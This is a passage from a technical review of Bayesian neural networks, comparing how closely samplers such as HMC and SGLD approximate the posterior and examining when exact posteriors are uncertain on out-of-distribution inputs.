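| Kumar and colleagues | One hidden layer of any width, fixed outer weights | Penalty above a threshold | Weights, at a speed with an unknown constant | Valid in principle, but the penalty suppresses disagreement |
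| Nickl and Wang | Nonlinear regression; worked example from physics | Curvature near the truth, good starting point | Parameters, through a log-concave surrogate | Yes where the conditions hold; networks generally violate them |
| Hron and colleagues | Very wide networks of any depth | Gaussian noise, width tending to infinity | Transformed weights and predictions | Yes in the limit, with no error bound at a given width |
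| Oberweis and Cayci | Wide networks in lazy training | Large output scaling | Training loss | No |
| Tsipory and colleagues | Deep networks of finite width | Width above βN, β above N | Training loss, down to a floor | No |

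## How close practical samplers come to the posterior

None of the theorems so far gives a useful bound on SGLD's error for an ordinary trained network. Experiments could estimate this error, but they need accurate posterior samples for comparison. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) set out to get the most accurate samples they could, however much computation it took.

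### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference

They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which treats the weights as the position of a particle sliding over the potential U. Each iteration gives the particle a random momentum, simulates its motion in many small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point. The accept-or-reject test removes ULA's discretization bias, and the momentum carries the chain much further than a random walk would.

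Izmailov and colleagues set the length of each trajectory to a quarter of the particle's oscillation on a spherical Gaussian as wide as the prior. On this target, the particle's position after a quarter of an oscillation depends only on its initial momentum, so the new sample is independent of the old one. With a step size of 0.00001, each sample takes 70,248 gradients, each computed over the full training set.

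Their main network was a 20-layer residual network trained on 40,960 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They replaced the usual ReLU units with smooth ones, which raised the acceptance rate, and did not add altered copies of the images to the training data. They ran three chains of 290 iterations each and discarded the first 50 iterations of each chain. The computation ran on 512 specialized processors and took over 60 million passes through the data, about 600,000 times as many as a 100-epoch training run. They also sampled a smaller recurrent network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative.

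### Checking convergence with R-hat

HMC samples the posterior exactly only as the run length goes to infinity, so Izmailov and colleagues used the R-hat diagnostic to check whether their chains were long enough. R-hat is the variance of a quantity over all chains pooled, divided by its average variance within single chains. It is close to 1 if all chains sample the same distribution and rises above 1 if they are stuck in different places, because the differences between their averages increase the pooled variance.

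R-hat was below 1.1 for 91% of the class probabilities on test photographs and 98% of those on test film reviews. It was also small for most weights but very large for some, so the chains were sampling different distributions over the weights. This need not affect an out-of-distribution flag if the chains differ only in the order of their hidden units.

Izmailov and colleagues also infer from their results that the posterior contains connected regions in which the networks compute quite different functions, which counts against picturing it as a set of isolated modes. On most test inputs, the predictions from a single HMC chain varied nearly as much as those from several chains. For the same total computation, two or three chains were only slightly better than one.

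R-hat uses only the samples it receives, so it can't reveal a mode that no chain visits. Suppose a region holds half of the posterior, but chains reach it from only 10% of starting points. There is a 73% chance that three chains all miss it, and every R-hat value may then be close to 1. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that undiscovered regions could contain most of the posterior.

R-hat also depends on the inputs used to compute it. Suppose one chain runs in each of the two modes of the earlier network, whose output is b(ax + z). On inputs with z = 0, like all the training data, both chains give the same distribution of predictions, so R-hat is 1. On the unfamiliar input x = 1, z = 1, the pooled variance is about 25 times the variance within a chain, so R-hat is well above 1. A check on familiar test inputs alone would therefore miss the disagreement between the chains. If both chains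 started in the same mode, R-hat would be 1 on every input.

### How far cheaper methods agree with the reference

Izmailov and colleagues compared HMC's predictions with those of methods that need less computation. They ran SGLD as a single chain for 10,000 epochs and kept 900 samples. Their deep ensemble had 50 networks, each trained separately from its own random starting weights. In the table, agreement is the share of images for which a method and HMC predict the same class. Distance is the total variation distance between their predicted class probabilities, averaged over images. The corrupted images are test photographs with noise, blur and other damage.

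| Method | Agreement | Distance | Agreement, corrupted images | Distance, corrupted images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 91.5% | 0.110 | 78.0% | 0.214 | 78.8% |
| SGLD with momentum and cyclical step sizes | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 | 76.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 | 77.0% |
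| Single trained network | 85.5% | 0.190 | 72.0% | 0.334 | 71.0% |

SGLD and the deep ensemble are about equally close to HMC, although only SGLD was designed to sample the posterior. (On ordinary images, the ensemble is closer to HMC than SGLD is according to the paper's text, but SGLD is slightly closer according to its figures.) Both are further from HMC than the HMC chains are from each other.

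A distance of 0.110 allows large errors in an uncertainty score. By the entropy bound given earlier for ten classes, predictive entropy could be wrong by as much as 0.85 bits on average. The actual error may be much smaller, since SGLD's entropies were distributed much like HMC's, though SGLD's predictions were slightly less confident overall. But the distance roughly doubles on corrupted images, so agreement on uncorrupted images is a poor guide to how well the samplers agree on corrupted ones.

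Samplers that matched the posterior more closely were not more accurate on the corrupted images. HMC was slightly less accurate than a single trained network, and SGLD was more accurate than its variant with momentum and cyclical step sizes, even though that variant was closer to HMC.

To detect out-of-distribution inputs, Izmailov and colleagues used the averaged network's confidence in its predicted class. HMC reached an AUROC of 85.7% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, and 88.1% on house numbers. The deep ensemble scored 85.3% on both. A specialized detector scored 88.2% and 99.1% using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a network's internal features are from those of the training classes. HMC, which computed the posterior most carefully, scored 11 points lower on house numbers than this detector, which does not sample weights. The posterior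 itself may be at fault, in which case better sampling would not help.

### Sharpened posteriors

Many experiments sample a cold posterior instead of the ordinary one. They divide U by a temperature T below 1, so the density becomes proportional to exp(−U/T). The factor 1/T acts like the inverse temperature β, except that it multiplies the prior's term as well as the loss. SGLD can sample this target by multiplying the variance of its injected noise by T.

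Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian networks predicted worse than a single trained network at T = 1, and much better at lower temperatures. Izmailov and colleagues reran Wenzel's code and traced most of this cold posterior effect to data augmentation. Altered copies of the training images act like extra data that the formula for the posterior doesn't include, and lowering the temperature partly compensates. Without augmentation, the effect disappeared. When they ran HMC on the film reviews, T = 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried.

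Later work points to other causes of the cold posterior effect. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) tested several approximate methods on the same kind of network and the same reviews. The effect was strong for Gaussian approximations but very mild for SGLD-type samplers, which suggests that crude approximations are part of the cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that a wrong prior or likelihood produces the effect only if the posterior underfits the data. The thesis also shows that a cold posterior is the ordinary posterior of a model with a different prior and likelihood. Cooling can therefore be consistent with Bayesian reasoning, but anyone certifying a flag would have to certify it for that other model.

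Cooling affects a flag because it reduces disagreement. For a Gaussian posterior, T = 0.01 divides every standard deviation by 10. In the earlier logistic regression example, distant inputs along a direction with m/s = 1 had a mutual information of 0.63 bits. Cooling raises m/s to 10, and the mutual information falls to almost zero. The effect can be even stronger when the posterior has several modes. A mode whose potential is 1 above the best mode's has 37% of the best mode's density at T = 1, but only e⁻¹⁰⁰ of it at T = 0.01.

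*Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) uses such a temperature, T = 0.01, in its experiments with data augmentation, though not in its detection tests. *Priors Matter* (2025) studies agents that learn the value of actions by trial and error, and finds that lower temperatures are associated with better performance. It describes sharpening the posterior in this way as deliberately underestimating uncertainty.

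Bruno and colleagues change the target in a different way. Their version of SGLD computes each gradient at randomly perturbed weights, which on average adds a multiple of the Hessian's trace to the loss, so the chain favours flat minima. They bound the Wasserstein distance between the samples and this altered target, provided that the gradients are Lipschitz and pull inwards far from the origin. But even a perfect sampler for this target would not return the ordinary posterior. With β = 50,000 and their rule for the size of the perturbation, the flatter of two minima with the same loss has about 670 times the density if their traces differ by 0.1.

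### Measuring accuracy around one solution

Since samplers rarely cover the whole posterior, Hitchcock and Hoogland ask a more limited question, whether they sample correctly in the neighbourhood of a single solution. They use deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn without any activation function. For these networks, the local learning coefficient introduced earlier has a known exact value, even at degenerate minima. A sampler's estimate of it is

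Nβ × (average loss over the samples − loss at the solution).

The benchmark uses a Gaussian prior centred on the solution to keep the chain nearby. It tests five samplers on networks of up to about 100 million weights: SGLD, two versions that adapt the step size for each weight (named after the optimizers RMSProp and Adam), and two that add momentum. The adaptive versions gave accurate estimates over the widest range of step sizes. Plain SGLD was also accurate on average at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of its runs diverged at those same step sizes.

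Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer the RMSProp version of SGLD because it fails visibly when the steps are too large. On a small language model, steps that were too large made it return invalid numbers, whereas plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong estimates without warning. The result helps in choosing a sampler, but no theorem explains it. Rensmeyer and Niggemann found that adaptive steps can bias the samples, which is a reason to keep testing.

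The coefficient is also a single number, so a sampler can estimate it correctly even when its samples don't match the posterior. At an ordinary minimum with d weights, the coefficient is d/2. Suppose a sampler doubles the variance in half of the directions and gives the other half none. The errors cancel in the average loss, so the estimate is still d/2. But the sampled networks would all make the same prediction for any input whose prediction depends only on the directions without variance.

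Some detectors need only local samples. The detector in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) runs a single RMSProp-SGLD chain close to the trained weights and records the loss on every trusted and test example at each step. It scores a test example by how strongly its losses correlate with those of the trusted examples. This score does not depend on finding other modes, and its justification does not require the chain to have sampled the full posterior.

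### Samplers with less bias

Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, reduce the minibatch error without an accept-or-reject test. Their sampler uses momentum and goes through all the minibatches in a random order, then in reverse, so the leading errors from the two passes cancel. They prove that the bias in W2 is proportional to h²√d, so halving the step size h cuts the bias to a quarter.

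The proof requires the potential of every minibatch to be strongly convex and smooth, with a Hessian that doesn't change too quickly. Logistic regression can meet these conditions. Paulin and colleagues tested the sampler on logistic regression with images of clothing and measured the bias in the predicted probability of the correct class on 10,000 test images. The bias fell like h², as the theory predicts for the weights. This directly tests premise 2 on familiar inputs.

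For convolutional networks, they sample a local target. They first train a network to a solution θ*, then add ‖θ − θ*‖²/(2ρ²) to the potential with ρ = 0.14 and keep every weight within 6ρ of its trained value. The added term makes the potential strongly convex if it outweighs all the negative curvature in that region. Four chains started close to the same solution, and R-hat for the average training loss was close to 1. This is good evidence that the loss is consistent across chains on the local target, but it is not evidence about other solutions, which the chains could not reach.

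The local target also limits disagreement among the sampled networks. If the data leave a direction undetermined and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the added term reduces the standard deviation in that direction to 0.14. A flag depends on variation in such directions to detect unfamiliar features.

Paulin and colleagues combine samples from up to 16 separately trained solutions to cover more of the posterior. On clothing images, photographs of faces and chest X-rays, the combined samples were better calibrated than ordinary ensembles of the same size, meaning their predicted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies. Samplers that targeted the whole posterior did worse on the clothing images with the same number of epochs. So restricting the target can improve predictions even though it moves the samples away from the stated posterior.

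An accept-or-reject test removes the bias completely in the long run. Carter and Sell (2025), in *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, add this test to a Langevin sampler designed for many dimensions. Their simulated regression task has 100 data points and a network with two hidden layers of 50 units, or about 2,700 weights, so computing the full loss at every step takes little computation. They give later units in each layer a smaller prior variance, so the units are no longer interchangeable and some of the duplicate modes disappear. To save computation, they also propose networks in which only 13 or 46 of the weights are random and the rest are fixed, but samples from these networks omit any uncertainty about the fixed weights.

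The accept-or-reject test does not limit how long the chain takes to reach the posterior. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025) write in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* that the best current samplers still have difficulty with the many modes of network posteriors and take much longer than ordinary training, even for small networks. They therefore combine a newer Langevin-type sampler with ensembles. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* describes a recent practice of starting chains from trained solutions so that they begin in probable regions. Like random starting points, trained ones do not correct each region's share of the samples.

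### Langevin samples as detectors

An early test suggested that the injected noise matters little. In *Scalable Natural Gradient Langevin Dynamics in Practice*, Palacci and Hess (2018) trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters in various fonts. A single network trained in the usual way was very confident about the letters. SGLD, two variants with rescaled noise, and plain gradient descent at a constant learning rate all gave less confident predictions, with similar distributions. Palacci and Hess recommend the constant learning rate because it requires no change to ordinary training.

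None of their Langevin chains had converged. Almost none of the weights had settled into a stable distribution, and longer runs did not help. The earlier Gaussian example may explain the similar results. With 60,000 examples and minibatches of 512, as in their experiment, the minibatch noise in that model exceeds the injected noise whenever η is above 0.017. At larger step sizes, SGLD and constant-rate gradient descent become nearly the same algorithm.

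Kim and colleagues compared several samplers in 2025, using the same type of network as Izmailov and colleagues. Their own method replaces each weight matrix W with a product PVQ and samples the three factors. The network can still compute the same functions, but a small change in one factor can produce a larger change in W, which helps the chain explore. The table gives AUROC by predictive entropy for networks trained on CIFAR-10, as the mean and standard deviation over four runs.

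| Sampler | House numbers | Photographs of scenes |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 78.4% ± 3.1 | 85.3% ± 1.5 |
| SGLD with adaptive steps | 74.5% ± 0.9 | 85.5% ± 0.9 |
| SGLD with momentum | 79.0% ± 5.1 | 86.0% ± 1.8 |
| Momentum with a thermostat | 77.6% ± 1.4 | 86.4% ± 0.9 |
| Momentum with expanded parameters | 83.2% ± 1.4 | 88.4% ± 0.7 |

The expanded sampler was best on both datasets but still made many errors. On the house-number test, at the threshold that classified 95% of one group correctly, it classified only 63% of the other group correctly.

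Kim and colleagues also started chains from one of the HMC checkpoints and compared ten samples from each method. Ensemble ambiguity, a measure of disagreement between networks, was 0.347 for HMC, 0.339 for the expanded sampler and 0.162 for the ordinary momentum sampler. This suggests that ordinary chains understate disagreement in runs of practical length, although minibatch noise causes a chain that has fully converged on a simple target to overstate it.

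Similar disagreement does not prove that the expanded sampler has the right distribution. The accompanying theorem gives only an upper limit on the distance between successive samples. This limit grows with the number of factors, but a chain that barely moves still satisfies it. The expansion may also change the target distribution, because independent Gaussian priors on the factors do not give a Gaussian prior on their product.

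Bayesian methods have a larger advantage when training data is scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) trained networks on 500 to 5,000 handwritten digits and tested them on clothing, letters and two sets of handwritten characters. With 500 digits, predictive entropy from the Bayesian network gave an average AUROC of 86%, compared with 47% for the entropy of a single network, which is worse than guessing. With 5,000 digits, the averages were 96% and 79%.

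These experiments fitted an independent Gaussian to each weight rather than using Langevin sampling, and for the digits they reduced the influence of the prior to a tenth of its proper strength. The single network had no prior and, when trained on 500 digits, classified 84% of test digits correctly, compared with 93% for the Bayesian network. Some of the gain may therefore come from regularization rather than disagreement between networks. On 5,000 photographs, with weights pretrained on a much larger dataset, the advantage in predictive entropy shrank to less than one point, and mutual information did much worse than either entropy score.

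In more realistic tests, separately trained networks tend to do best. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (Sørensen, Richter and colleagues, 2026) compared nine methods, including SGLD, for classifying sleep stages in rodents. The networks were trained on recordings from ordinary mice and tested on five groups that differed in genotype, laboratory or species. Methods that combined several independent solutions did best overall, while SGLD explored the region around one trained solution. Averaging over networks often improved the detection of unfamiliar recordings and signal artifacts, but did not help find segments on which human scorers disagreed.

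Hofman and colleagues find a similar advantage on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Deep ensembles clearly outperformed a single network at detecting images very different from the training data, but the single network was highly competitive in a separate test where the system could decline to classify uncertain images.

### Interpreting scores from chains that have not converged

A detector can be useful even if its chain has not converged. Once the chain has stopped, the detector is a fixed set of networks with a formula for the score, so its error rates can be measured directly. With 10,000 independent in-distribution test images and as many out-of-distribution ones, the standard error of a measured miss rate or false-alarm rate is at most half a percentage point. However the networks were produced, the measured rates apply to future inputs as long as those inputs resemble the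 test images.

A high score is weak evidence that the samples represent the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues' deep ensemble, which does not sample the posterior, came within half a point of HMC on CIFAR-100. Palacci and Hess obtained similar confidence on unfamiliar letters with and without injected noise.

A score measured for one run also may not apply to the next. If the chains had converged and produced enough samples, repeated runs would give nearly the same networks on average and nearly the same AUROC. In Kim and colleagues' test on house numbers, the momentum sampler's AUROC had a standard deviation of 5.1 points over four runs. Some of that variation could come from too few samples or from chains that ended up in different regions.

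Differences between experiments are larger still. For networks trained on ten classes of photographs and tested on house numbers, SGLD scored 78.4% in Kim and colleagues' experiments and 97.66% in the results quoted by Bruno and colleagues. The training procedures differed, so the 19-point gap can't be attributed to the sampler alone. Knowing only that a detector uses SGLD is therefore not enough to predict how well it will work. The prediction also depends on the architecture, data augmentation, temperature, step sizes and starting point, and a developer who changes any of these has to measure the error rates again.

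## Whether the exact posterior is uncertain on unfamiliar inputs

Premise 4 holds that the exact posterior's uncertainty score is high on OOD inputs. No sampler can make this true, so we can assume sampling is perfect. The premise fails in the earlier logistic regression example, where nearly every plausible model classifies an arbitrarily distant input the same way. Whether it holds for neural networks depends on what counts as OOD and on how much the functions favoured by the prior can differ away from the data.

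### What counts as out-of-distribution

D'Angelo and Henning define OOD by the distribution p(x) of the training inputs and its support. They don't claim that this definition is satisfactory, but they point out that without some definition, nobody can derive a detection guarantee from assumptions that users can check.

Defining OOD inputs as those outside the support works poorly for images. If photographs lie on a thin surface in the space of all pixel values, faint camera noise moves them off it. Every slightly noisy photograph would then be OOD, although a person would see no difference.

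A threshold on the density p(x) has a different problem, because it can accept inputs that practically never occur. Suppose that inputs with 784 coordinates follow a standard Gaussian. Nearly all of them have a length close to 28, but the density is highest at the origin, where it is about 10¹⁷⁰ times the density at a typical input, so the threshold would accept the origin. D'Angelo and Henning mention a remedy from information theory, the typical set, but note that it would require judging sets of inputs instead of single ones.

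Densities also depend on the scale of measurement. If a brightness x is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is the same at every value. Recording x² instead makes the density at x = 0.1 ten times the density at x = 1.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that even a perfect model of p(x) would not determine the best test for unfamiliar inputs, because that test also depends on where those inputs come from. In their example, familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0, unfamiliar inputs follow one with mean 2, and both have variance 1. Flagging inputs with a low p(x) gives an AUROC of 85.5%. Flagging large values of x gives 92.1%, but the same rule would score 7.9% if the unfamiliar inputs had mean −2. Using features of ImageNet photographs, Li and colleagues also found that detection improved steadily as they made their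 density model fit the familiar data worse.

They also separate two kinds of shift. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to a class that the network has no label for, for example when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a photo of an airplane. In a covariate shift, the right label still exists but the input looks different, perhaps because it came from another hospital's scanner. Users may want a warning in the first case and a correct answer in the second.

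A Bayesian classifier does not estimate p(x) at all. If the inputs come from a distribution that doesn't involve the network's weights, the posterior is

p(θ | D) ∝ p(θ) · ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ) p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) ∝ p(θ) · ∏ᵢ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ).

The factors p(xᵢ) are the same for every θ, so they cancel in the posterior. The training inputs therefore affect the posterior only through how likely each θ makes their labels. If the labels in one region also determine the predictions in a second region, the score can be low in both, even if inputs from the second region are rare.

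### Two hypotheses

D'Angelo and Henning illustrate this with a model that contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. The data come from g and cover a limited range. After enough observations, the posterior puts nearly all of its probability on g. Functions drawn from the posterior then almost always agree, even at inputs far outside the range of the data.

For example, let g and h differ by 1 at every input, with a noise variance of 1 and equal prior probabilities. Before any data arrive, the standard deviation of the prediction is 0.5. After 20 observations, the log odds in favour of g average 10, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1. The standard deviation is then 0.007, both at a training input and at an input a million units away.

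Bayes' rule is working correctly here. If g also described the distant inputs, confidence there would be justified. But the process that produced the labels may not define a correct label for inputs outside the training distribution. A digit classifier shown a photograph of a shoe still returns probabilities for the ten digits, although no digit is the right label.

A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that this flexibility alone does not ensure uncertainty on OOD inputs, because whether the functions that remain plausible after training disagree there depends on how much probability the prior gives each of them.

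Li and colleagues extend the argument to large datasets. As familiar data accumulate, the posterior concentrates and models drawn from it disagree less, even though unfamiliar inputs can still occur. They took features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a Bayesian last layer to tell airplanes, dogs and trucks apart. As the training set grew, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of a single network.

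This does not happen in every model. D'Angelo and Henning note that disagreement outside the support of the training inputs may persist even with infinite data, because the data may never constrain the functions there. In the earlier digit experiments, Raina and Schmah's Bayesian network detected unfamiliar images better with 5,000 training digits than with 500. They trained the whole network, so its features may have improved with more data, whereas Li and colleagues kept the features fixed.

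A network's features may not distinguish an unfamiliar class from a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and a detector based on distances between features scored only 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Training does little to make a network learn what separates dogs from cats when the training data contains no dogs. If all the plausible networks rely on features that the two animals share, they will all classify dogs as cats.

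### Exact inference in infinitely wide networks

D'Angelo and Henning test premise 4 without sampling error by studying networks with infinitely many hidden units. Each unit's input is a sum of many independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian as the layer below gets wider. In the limit, the prior over the network's functions is a Gaussian process, which means that the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian.

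A Gaussian process with mean zero is fully specified by its kernel k(x, x′), the prior covariance between the function's values at x and x′. For a network, the activation function and the prior variances of the weights and biases determine the kernel. With one hidden layer of ReLU units and no biases, it is proportional to

‖x‖ · ‖x′‖ · (sin φ + (π − φ) cos φ),

where φ is the angle between x and x′. For regression with Gaussian noise of variance s², the posterior is also Gaussian, and its variance at a new input x is

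k(x, x) − k(x, X)(K + s²I)⁻¹k(X, x).

Here X stands for the training inputs and K is the matrix of kernel values between them. The formula takes the prior variance at x and subtracts the amount by which the training data reduce it. This gives the exact posterior variance without a Markov chain.

D'Angelo and Henning compare network kernels with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2l²)), where l is a length scale. The RBF kernel's prior variance is 1 everywhere, and its covariance between two inputs depends only on the distance between them. Far from all training inputs, the term subtracted from the prior variance approaches 0, so the posterior variance approaches 1.

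They relate this to kernel density estimation, which estimates p(x) by placing a small bump at each training input and adding them up. The subtracted term is a weighted sum of similar bumps, so the posterior variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of p(x). The analogy requires a constant prior variance and a covariance that falls with distance, and the ReLU kernel has neither.

A single training input, x = 2, is enough to show the difference. In the table, inputs are one-dimensional, the noise variance is 0.02 and the RBF length scale is 1. The ReLU kernel is scaled so that both priors have a standard deviation of 1 at x = 2.

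| New input x | Posterior standard deviation, RBF | Posterior standard deviation, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 2 (training input) | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1.40 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the RBF model flags every input in the table except the training input. The ReLU model misses x = 0 and x = 4, although they are just as far from the training input as each other and the RBF model is almost completely uncertain about both. (The exact zero at the origin is due to the missing biases.)

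At x = 20 the ReLU model's standard deviation is above the threshold, but its average prediction has grown too. If the training label was 1, the average is 9.8, seven standard deviations above zero. Nearly every function drawn from this posterior is positive at x = 20, so a classifier that used the sign of the output would predict the positive class with near certainty.

### Two clusters and two rings

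D'Angelo and Henning then took 20 training points from two Gaussian clusters, centred at (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and mapped the exact posterior standard deviation around them. With the RBF kernel, uncertainty was low in the clusters and high elsewhere. With the kernel of an infinitely wide ReLU network, the low-uncertainty region extended into areas without data and did not follow the clusters. Networks with other common activation functions also fitted the training data well but produced very different maps of uncertainty, none of which reflected p(x).

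For finite networks, they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with five chains of 5,000 steps each. Even at moderate widths, the maps resembled those of the corresponding infinite networks. The same pattern appeared when they treated the clusters as two classes and sampled the posterior of a classifier. Because these networks are small, sampling error is unlikely to explain the missing uncertainty.

In a harder test, 50 training points lay on two concentric rings. The centre and the gap between the rings contain no data, so a good detector should be uncertain in both. ReLU networks were not, and only the RBF kernel and networks built from RBF units were uncertain enough there to detect outliers.

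These experiments show that exact Bayesian inference doesn't always make a network uncertain away from its data. They don't give an error rate for large image classifiers. D'Angelo and Henning judged the maps by eye, which is possible only in two dimensions.

### When a better prior lowers the score

Building knowledge of the task into the prior often improves predictions. D'Angelo and Henning argue that it can also reduce uncertainty on OOD inputs. They generated 35 noisy observations of a sine wave over about two periods and fitted them once with the RBF kernel and once with a periodic kernel.

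The periodic kernel predicted held-out data better than the RBF kernel, with a mean squared error of 0.014 compared with 0.029. The average log probability of the training data was also higher by 4.1, or a factor of about 58 in probability. But under a kernel with a fixed period, the function has the same value at x and one period later, so an input a thousand periods away has the same uncertainty as its counterpart in the training range.

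If the function is periodic, the model's confidence is justified. An input from outside the training distribution should then trigger a flag meant to detect such inputs, but not one meant to detect wrong predictions. The same score therefore cannot serve both purposes in this example.

Image classifiers have similar knowledge built in. Li and colleagues point out that convolutional layers and data augmentation are meant to keep predictions unchanged under shifts that don't affect the label. If an architecture gives exactly the same output for an image and a displaced copy, every sampled network does too, and no score computed from the predictions can detect the displacement.

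### Dead pixels

In other directions the exact posterior is as uncertain as the prior. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image. The first layer multiplies these "dead" pixels by weights. The products are always zero in training, so these weights don't affect any training prediction, and the likelihood doesn't depend on them.

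If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior, no matter how many images the training set contains. Ordinary training with weight decay instead optimizes for the most probable weights, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution. Under a zero-mean Gaussian prior, this sets the unused weight to zero.

Suppose that 100 dead pixels light up with intensity 1 at test time. If each weight has a prior standard deviation of 0.1, the input to each hidden unit changes by an amount that varies across sampled networks with standard deviation 0.1 × √100 = 1. The inputs to the MAP network's hidden units don't change, so its prediction stays the same.

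Izmailov and colleagues extend the result from individual black pixels to any direction in which the training inputs never vary, and to convolutional layers, where the relevant inputs are small patches of the image. They confirmed on digits that the sampled first-layer weights follow the prior along directions in which the inputs vary little. Adding noise along the 50 directions with the least variation hurt the Bayesian network's performance but not the MAP network's, while noise along the 50 directions with the most variation affected both similarly.

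The extra disagreement can help detect a change that doesn't affect the MAP network's output, but it also makes some otherwise correct predictions wrong. In the earlier HMC experiments on small photographs, the Bayesian network was over five percentage points more accurate than the MAP network on ordinary test images. On the most heavily pixelated images, it classified 44% correctly, compared with 69% for the MAP network, even though the objects were still clearly recognizable.

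Lower accuracy might be acceptable if the Bayesian network signalled its mistakes. In Izmailov and colleagues' tests with a smaller network, its probabilities were better calibrated than the MAP network's on average over the corruptions. But under the strongest impulse noise and pixelation, they were worse calibrated, and the Bayesian network assigned lower probability to the correct class than the MAP network did. A deep ensemble did much better than both at high levels of corruption.

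The problem also appears with very little data, because a small sample may not vary in directions that matter for later inputs. With 50 training digits, Izmailov and colleagues' HMC-sampled network was 53.4% accurate, compared with 66.4% for the MAP network. With 1,000 digits, the two were practically equal. Raina and Schmah's opposite result at 500 digits came from a cruder approximation of the posterior and a baseline without a prior.

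Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that, in the first layer, gives each direction a variance proportional to how much the training inputs vary along it, plus a small constant ε. This prior made the Bayesian network considerably more robust in most of their tests and competitive with deep ensembles. It also removes disagreement that a flag could have used. With ε = 0.0001, the standard deviation of the unused weights falls from 0.1 to 0.01, and the change in each hidden unit's input in the dead-pixel example falls from 1 to 0.1.

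### Designing the prior for detection

If the usual priors give too little uncertainty in the wrong places, a natural response is to choose a better prior. Because the behavior of the functions is what matters, several methods, known as function-space priors, start from a desired distribution over functions, such as a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, and look for a distribution over weights that reproduces it.

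D'Angelo and Henning object that such methods enforce the desired behaviour only on inputs that the user specifies. They illustrate this with the ridgelet prior, which provably reproduces a given Gaussian process on a chosen domain. For a tanh network with 3,000 hidden units, functions drawn from the prior looked as intended within that domain but not outside it. A function-space prior can therefore produce the intended uncertainty in a region known in advance, but OOD inputs are a problem largely because nobody knows beforehand where they will be.

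Another approach is to choose activation functions that make the network's kernel sensitive to distance. Networks with cosine units have a kernel close to the RBF kernel except near the origin, and their uncertainty in the two-cluster experiment was qualitatively the same as the RBF kernel's. Networks with RBF units have a kernel close to the RBF kernel near the origin, but their prior variance shrinks with distance from it. At three times the kernel's characteristic scale, the hidden units' contribution to that variance is about 0.0001 of its value at the origin. A very distant input can therefore have low uncertainty because its prior variance was already low.

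Even the RBF kernel loses its advantage on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained Gaussian processes on 1,000 images of two digits and tested them on the other eight digits and on pictures of clothing. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Kernel | Other digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 84.9% | 89.3% |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 88.4% | 99.0% |
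| ReLU network, one hidden layer | 88.4% | 99.5% |

The RBF kernel measures distance pixel by pixel, which is a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing. Some of the unfamiliar images were closer to a training image than some of the familiar test images were. A short length scale therefore makes the posterior uncertain on familiar test images, while a long one makes it confident on unfamiliar images, and no length scale avoids both errors.

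The ReLU network scored 99.5% on clothing images, so a kernel without a theoretical justification can still detect out-of-distribution inputs well. But when D'Angelo and Henning searched planes through image space for the points where this network was least uncertain, the images they found barely looked like digits.

### Confidence far from the data

In tests on pairs of classes, Kristiadi and colleagues also compared Bayesian averaging with a single ReLU network far from the data, on images of random noise multiplied by 100. For the two digits hardest to tell apart, the single network had an AUROC of 0.2%, so it was almost always more confident about the noise than about the digits. Bayesian averaging with a Gaussian approximation over the last layer's weights raised the AUROC to 99.6%.

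The improvement did not occur in every case. With all ten digits and noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer approximation was 99.9% confident on average and its AUROC was only 9.6%, while an approximation over all layers reached an AUROC of 97.3%. Kristiadi and colleagues also chose the prior variance partly by requiring high uncertainty on noise images. The results therefore show that a suitable prior can fix this kind of overconfidence, but not that the posterior does so without such tuning.

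Kristiadi and colleagues' infinite-feature extension adds a random function to the network. They prove that, under the usual approximations, the extended network's predictions become uniform far from the data for any number of classes. But the added variance is negligible near the origin, where they assume the data lie, so the guarantee is of little use for unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size.

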